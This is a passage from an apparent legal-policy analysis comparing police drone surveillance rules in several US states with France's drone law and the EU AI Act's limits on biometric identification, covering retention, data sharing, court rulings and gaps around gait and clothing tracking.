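The 30-day limit has exceptions too. A supervisor may keep particular information if it is relevant to an investigation or if there is reasonable suspicion that it contains evidence of a crime. This is narrower than Baltimore's practice of keeping whole days of images, but the supervisor does not need a judge's approval. Even a strict 30-day limit would leave a busy department with plenty of video to search. If Las Vegas police kept flying drones at their April 2026 pace and recorded every flight in full, they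 would have about 540 hours of video at any time.

It is also unclear whether deletion rules cover information that software extracts from the video. Illinois police must delete "all information gathered by the drone," which should include a list of every vehicle the software found. A department might argue that its own computers created the list after the flight. That argument would be weak, since nearly every entry would come from the drone's camera, but a clearer law would explicitly cover tracks and indexes as well as images.

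### Private drones, shared databases and federal flights

Police can also get aerial video recorded by others. Illinois generally bars police from directing a private drone, or acquiring information from one, when they could not fly their own. But a private owner may voluntarily give them video, even if they asked for it. The same limits on keeping and sharing then apply, so a company's archive would not become a permanent police archive. Virginia's drone law does not cover private flights, and Florida's private-property rule would not normally cover a company that records streets.

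Illinois has the clearest limits on sharing. Police may not sell drone information, and they may give it to another government agency only if they reasonably suspect that it contains evidence of a crime or if it is relevant to an investigation or trial. A department that uploaded all its drone video to a regional database would probably violate this rule. But the rule covers only information that leaves the department, so an Illinois detective could still compare drone video with plate-reader records from other cities.

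States can control what their own police and courts do, but the U.S. Constitution generally prevents them from regulating the operations of federal agencies. U.S. Customs and Border Protection flew large Predator drones over protests in Minneapolis in 2020 and in Los Angeles in 2025. A state warrant law would not have applied to those flights.

Virginia tried to use that control in 2026. Its state and local police may not have an immigration enforcement agreement with U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) unless ICE promises not to use drones or other aerial surveillance on Virginia residents for immigration enforcement. The promise does not cover people who are in the country unlawfully and have been convicted of certain crimes. Agreements without these terms became void in September, according to the Virginia Department of Juvenile Justice. ICE can avoid these limits by declining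 to sign an agreement.

Nevada instead bars its courts from admitting drone images that a federal agency obtained in a way inconsistent with the state's warrant rule, and bars state and local police from using those images to justify an investigation. This stops Nevada police from asking a federal agency to film a backyard when the police could not lawfully film it themselves. It does not protect someone recorded on a public street, where Nevada requires no warrant. A federal court could also still admit the backyard images, because federal courts generally do not exclude evidence for violations of state law.

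## France's drone law and the EU's AI Act

Florida, Illinois and Virginia ban most police drone flights, with listed exceptions. France's rule is broader, because French and European data protection law requires police to have a legal text authorizing them to film identifiable people from the air, whether or not an American court would call the flight a search. In 2020 and 2021, French judges and regulators stopped police drone flights because no such text existed, and Parliament needed two attempts to write one. The resulting law covers cameras on any aircraft, including piloted ones, so it would cover planes like Baltimore's.

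### A drone without a memory card

From March 18, 2020, Paris police flew a drone every day to look for gatherings that broke the pandemic lockdown. Two groups, La Quadrature du Net and the Ligue des droits de l'homme, asked a judge to stop the flights. They lost, then appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

The Conseil d'État's *Ordonnance du 18 mai 2020* (2020) describes unusually restrained surveillance. Police used one drone at a time and filmed for two or three hours a day on average. They flew it at 80 to 100 meters with a wide-angle view, without using the zoom. The drones no longer had memory cards, so they kept no images. Officers at a command center watched live and could send a patrol to break up a gathering, but they were not trying to identify anyone.

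The judge accepted that the drone flights had a legitimate purpose and did not in themselves seriously violate anyone's rights, but still ruled against the state. The restrictions on the flights came from a police memo dated May 14, the day before the hearing, and nothing in the equipment stopped officers from flying lower or zooming in. Because the drones could collect images of identifiable people, the images counted as personal data. The government therefore needed a decree or ministerial order, issued after an opinion from CNIL, the data protection authority. The judge ordered police to stop the flights until the government issued one, or until the drones were fitted with technology that made identification impossible however they were used.

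Unlike the U.S. Supreme Court in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the French judge considered both what the cameras had shown so far and what they could reveal. That approach is harder for police to get around by issuing a last-minute memo.

Paris police then began using software to blur drone video of protests before it reached the command center. On December 22, 2020, the Conseil d'État held in *Decision n° 446155* that this made no difference, because the drones still collected identifiable images and blurring was only one step in processing them. It suspended the protest flights and noted that the interior minister had not shown that police needed drones to keep protests safe.

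CNIL reached the same conclusion in a wider investigation of the interior ministry, which had at first claimed that nobody in the video was identifiable. CNIL's *Délibération SAN-2021-003 du 12 janvier 2021* (2021) reports that inspectors had Paris police make a test flight and found that people could be identified in the video. The drones CNIL examined had flown at 30 to 120 meters, with lenses that could magnify six to twenty times. Blurring did not prevent pilots from seeing the original video, and engineers could recover it for others, though the ministry described this as laborious in its own note. Police had also used drones to watch drug dealing and street racing. MediaLaws' *CNIL sanctions Ministry of Interior for unlawful use of drones* reports that CNIL ordered the ministry to stop using drones until it complied with the law.

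### The second law

Parliament had already begun writing a law to authorize police drones. The Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which can review a law before it takes effect, struck down the first version in *Décision n° 2021-817 DC du 20 mai 2021* (2021). La Quadrature du Net (2021) stresses that the Council objected to the long list of permitted purposes. The law also set no general limit on how long an authorization could last or how large an area it could cover.

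The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2021-834 DC* (2022) mostly upheld a second law. The Council reasoned that police need special safeguards to use drones because drones can film very many people without being noticed and follow them over a wide area. The table gives the rules for preventive policing, as that decision and the Conseil d'État's *Décision du 30 décembre 2024* (2024) describe them. The prefect is the national government's representative in each of France's departments.

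| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Preventing violence, theft or trafficking in places especially exposed to them; protecting exposed public buildings; security at gatherings likely to cause serious disorder; preventing terrorism; managing traffic for public order; watching borders; rescuing people |
| Authorization | A written order from the prefect, with reasons, before the flight |
| Area | No larger than strictly necessary |
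| Cameras | The order limits how many may record at once, and the interior minister sets a maximum for each department |
| Time | The length of the gathering, or up to three months for other purposes, renewable |
| Homes | Police may not aim to film interiors or, specifically, entrances. If they do capture them, they must stop recording, or delete the images within 48 hours if they could not stop |
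| Retention | Seven days, during which nobody may look at the video except to report a crime to prosecutors; longer for use in legal or disciplinary proceedings, or for training if anonymized |
| Sound and software | No sound recording, no face recognition on the drone, and no automated linking with other personal data |

The Council added three conditions that the law's text lacked. A prefect may authorize drones only after checking that police have no less intrusive means, or that using such means would seriously endanger officers. A prefect may renew an authorization only if drones are still the only way to achieve the purpose. Police may not avoid the ban on face recognition by running the software on a computer on the ground.

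The Constitutional Council struck down two parts of the law. One would have let police fly drones for up to four hours in an emergency after merely informing the prefect. The Council objected that this power was not limited to specific, particularly serious cases. The other would have let municipal police use drones, partly for ordinary sports and cultural events. An American-style drone-as-first-responder program would therefore be very hard to run in France.

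France's retention rule does more to prevent retrospective tracking than any of the four American state laws. French police may keep video from preventive flights for at most seven days and may not browse it. The rule is weaker once video becomes evidence, because police may keep it for the case.

Criminal investigations have separate drone rules. The legislators who challenged the second law objected that an investigating judge could authorize flights for up to two years, but the Council upheld those rules, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's official commentary. The short limits in the table therefore apply mainly before a criminal investigation begins, and someone already under investigation can face much longer surveillance.

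### Necessity and proportionality

French courts review a prefect's order by asking whether police need the drone and whether the surveillance is proportionate to its purpose. A judge can consider how many people live in the area, how long the flights will last and whether officers on the ground could do the same work. CNIL (2025) lists similar factors for judging the scale of data collection, including the number of people affected and the area covered. People who challenge surveillance of a public street do not first have to prove a reasonable expectation of privacy, a requirement that often defeats such challenges in the United States.

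A court can suspend a police drone order even when the law permits its purpose. In 2026 a judge suspended an order that let gendarmes, who police mostly rural areas, use drones for rescues and missing-person searches in the Alpine department of Haute-Savoie, according to the Tribunal administratif de Grenoble's *Secours aux personnes, le tribunal administratif suspend l’utilisation des drones*. Rescue is on the statutory list, and even critics of police drones usually accept it. But the judge found the authorization disproportionate, according to Boero (2026) in *Les drones de la gendarmerie interdits de vol en Haute-Savoie*. Nobody can know in advance where a hiker will get lost, so an order that covers every likely rescue has to be broad. Without the emergency procedure that the Council struck down, a prefect must either write a broad order in advance or issue a new one while someone is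 missing.

On October 14, 2026, a Montpellier court refused to block a narrower-sounding drone surveillance operation around seven high schools, according to *Drones autour des lycées de Montpellier* (Barascud, 2026). The court had suspended an earlier order five days before. The challenger appealed to the Conseil d'État. A prefect who loses can evidently try again within days, which may lead to better orders or exhaust the people who challenge them.

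The Montpellier ruling is also weaker support for the police than it might seem, because an unlawful order can survive the urgent procedure the challenger used. That procedure requires a serious and *obviously* illegal violation of a fundamental freedom, and the judge should normally rule within 48 hours. Another procedure requires only urgency and serious doubt about an order's legality. The Conseil d'État applied that standard when it suspended the protest drones in 2020.

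Uncertainty about where trouble will occur is a fair reason to want an aerial view of a protest, but it creates a problem for the test, because the less police know, the larger the area they can justify watching. Before a national day of protest on September 10, 2025, the Paris police prefect cited this uncertainty as one reason drones were necessary, according to a filing summarized by the Tribunal administratif de Paris (2025). In a case before the Tribunal administratif de Bordeaux, challengers said that one authorized area was home to more than 1.5 million people and that the flights could last 38 hours.

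### Thousands of missions and an unknown number of orders

There appears to be no official national count of authorizations. The best figures are for flights and come from a Senate report, *Les moyens aériens de la gendarmerie et de la police nationales* (Belin, 2026).

| Force | Drones | Flight hours in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| National police, outside the Paris prefecture | 830 | 17,913 | Missions rose from 2,618 in 2024 to 4,909 in 2025 |
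| Gendarmerie | 1,350 | 21,030 | Hours rose from 3,775 in 2019 |
| Paris police air unit | 34 | 1,226 | Hours rose from 719 in 2023 |

In a country of nearly 70 million people, the three forces flew about 40,000 hours, 16 times as many as the Las Vegas police. The national police averaged about 3.6 hours per mission, compared with 17 minutes in Las Vegas. The longer missions fit a system built around planned operations instead of emergency calls. The French rules have not stopped drone use from growing, and a French mission may film one neighborhood for much longer than an American mission would.

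Prefects publish their orders in local bulletins, so anyone who wants a total has to collect them. La Quadrature du Net built a search engine for this purpose, which it describes in *Attrap, a tool to fight the lack of transparency in local surveillance*. The orders vary a great deal:

- The prefect of Calvados authorized drones around high schools near Caen for one day, from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., according to Sweet FM's *Blocus des lycées*.
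- The Préfecture de Paris' *Recueil des actes administratifs spécial N°75-2026-138* (2026) lists an order for drones during the clearance of a camp at Noisy-le-Sec.
- In Guadeloupe, gendarmes could fly over targeted neighborhoods at night for nearly five weeks, from January 22 to February 25, 2026, according to Le Courrier de Guadeloupe's *Anti-délinquance* (2026).

Civil liberties groups counted 82 drone orders for the protests of September 10, 2025, about 30 challenges and roughly a dozen suspensions, according to Particle News' *France Expands Police Drone Use for Sept. 18 Protests*. If those figures are right, challengers won about 40% of the time, but most orders took effect without a judge reviewing them. In *Vol au dessus d'un État de droit* (2025), the Syndicat des avocats de France, a lawyers' union, and its allies complained that police had put millions of people under aerial surveillance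 for several hours.

Those results suggest that the legal test is demanding but its enforcement depends on volunteers. A group has to find the order, hire a lawyer and get a hearing before the flights end. The Conseil d'État held in 2024 that officials must, as far as possible, publish an order early enough for someone to challenge it, but an order for a one-day protest still leaves very little time.

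The law sets no maximum number of renewals, so four consecutive three-month orders could cover a neighborhood for a year. The Council's condition that drones remain the only means should make each renewal harder to justify, since police have had three more months to find another way. But the prefect, who also directs the state's police in the department, decides whether that condition is met, and no judge has to approve the decision. A prefect could also change the boundaries slightly and issue a new order instead of a renewal. A court could eventually stop this under the ban on permanent surveillance, but the ban does not make clear when it must.

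### Software that looks for events

The drone law lets police capture, record and transmit images. It does not generally authorize software to analyze them, so Parliament separately authorized a trial of algorithmic video analysis in its 2023 law for the Paris Olympics. The trial covered fixed cameras and drones at large sports, recreational and cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious violence.

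Police could use software only to detect certain kinds of events in real time, such as an abandoned bag, a weapon, a fire, a fall or a dangerously dense crowd. The software could not use biometric data or link the video to other personal data. An alert could only draw an officer's attention and could not by itself justify action against anyone. The software trial survived a challenge to the law, which the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) covers.

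These limits address some of the problems with alerts about unusual behavior. A list of events fixed in advance is narrower than a search for anything suspicious, and an officer has to look before acting. But an alert that someone is walking against the crowd still points to a particular person, whom an officer may then follow on the screen.

The trial expired in March 2025. Parliament tried to extend it, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because lawmakers had attached it to an unrelated bill. A 2026 law for the 2030 Winter Olympics appears to have revived the trial until the end of 2027. Outside such trials, French police have no general permission to run this software on live public video. In criminal investigations, they can use some comparison software on recordings they already have, under separate rules.

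### The AI Act's two rules for police

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds limits on remote biometric identification. The term refers to software that identifies people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The Act treats live identification very differently from identification done later.

Police may not use real-time remote biometric identification in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

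1. searching for a missing person or for a specific victim of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
2. preventing a specific, imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
3. finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes the Act lists, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, police may look only for specific people, and they need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. In urgent cases they can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. The exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law allowing them, and countries may set stricter rules. French law already bans face recognition on video from preventive drone flights, so in France the AI Act matters more for other cameras and other kinds of biometrics.

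The rule for recorded video is weaker. Police who use biometric identification to search for a suspect in a recording must ask a court or other authority for approval within 48 hours. They do not need approval to make an initial identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime, which is probably the use they want most. They may not search recordings indiscriminately, with no link to a crime, a threat of a crime or a missing person. They must also document each use.

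The strict rule applies if software compares the faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people while the drone is overhead, but not if police run the same comparison the next morning, even though the crowd loses just as much privacy. The Act counts short delays as real time so that police cannot evade the ban by waiting a minute, but it does not specify how short the delay must be. Baltimore's analysts studied footage several hours after their planes recorded it, so the weaker rule would probably have applied to them if they had used biometric software.

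The ban on real-time identification has applied since February 2, 2025. The weaker rule for recordings is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these requirements, and negotiations in 2026 centered on a new start date of December 2, 2027. On that timetable, police do not yet have to follow the rule for recordings. Public authorities using systems that were on the market before the start date could have until August 2030 to comply.

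### Clothing and gait

Software can follow a person without learning their name, and French and EU law cover this unevenly. The French drone law bans *facial* recognition, which does not literally include recognizing people by their walk. The AI Act is broader, because its preamble lists gait, posture and body shape among the features that biometric software can recognize. The Act would probably prohibit police from using a drone to compare people's gaits with a police database in real time, and the French ban on automated linking should prevent this too.

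Re-identification is harder to classify. The AI Act defines biometric identification as establishing who someone is by comparison with stored data. Police could argue that software has identified nobody if it shows only that the man now at the station was at the square an hour earlier. A challenger could answer that the first video served as the reference database, and that singling someone out is what harms privacy. That reading is reasonable, but the Act's wording does not settle the question.

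Tracking people by their clothing is a clearer gap. A red jacket is not a biometric feature, so neither the AI Act's biometric rules nor the French ban on face recognition stops software from following one. French law still offers an argument against unauthorized tracking that most Americans lack. Since the rulings of 2020, police have needed a legal text authorizing what they do with personal data, and Parliament evidently thought that even detecting abandoned bags required one. Software that searches drone video by clothing should therefore need its own authorization too.

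That argument is strongest for searches across many recordings and weakest for one live flight. Suppose a drone's software keeps its camera on a protester in a red jacket for 20 minutes, until officers stop him and ask for identification. Police could say that the software only steers the camera, as a pilot would by hand. The police have not used facial recognition or biometric data, or linked any databases. A judge could still ask whether following him was necessary and proportionate, but the prefect would have approved the flight before anyone had noticed him.
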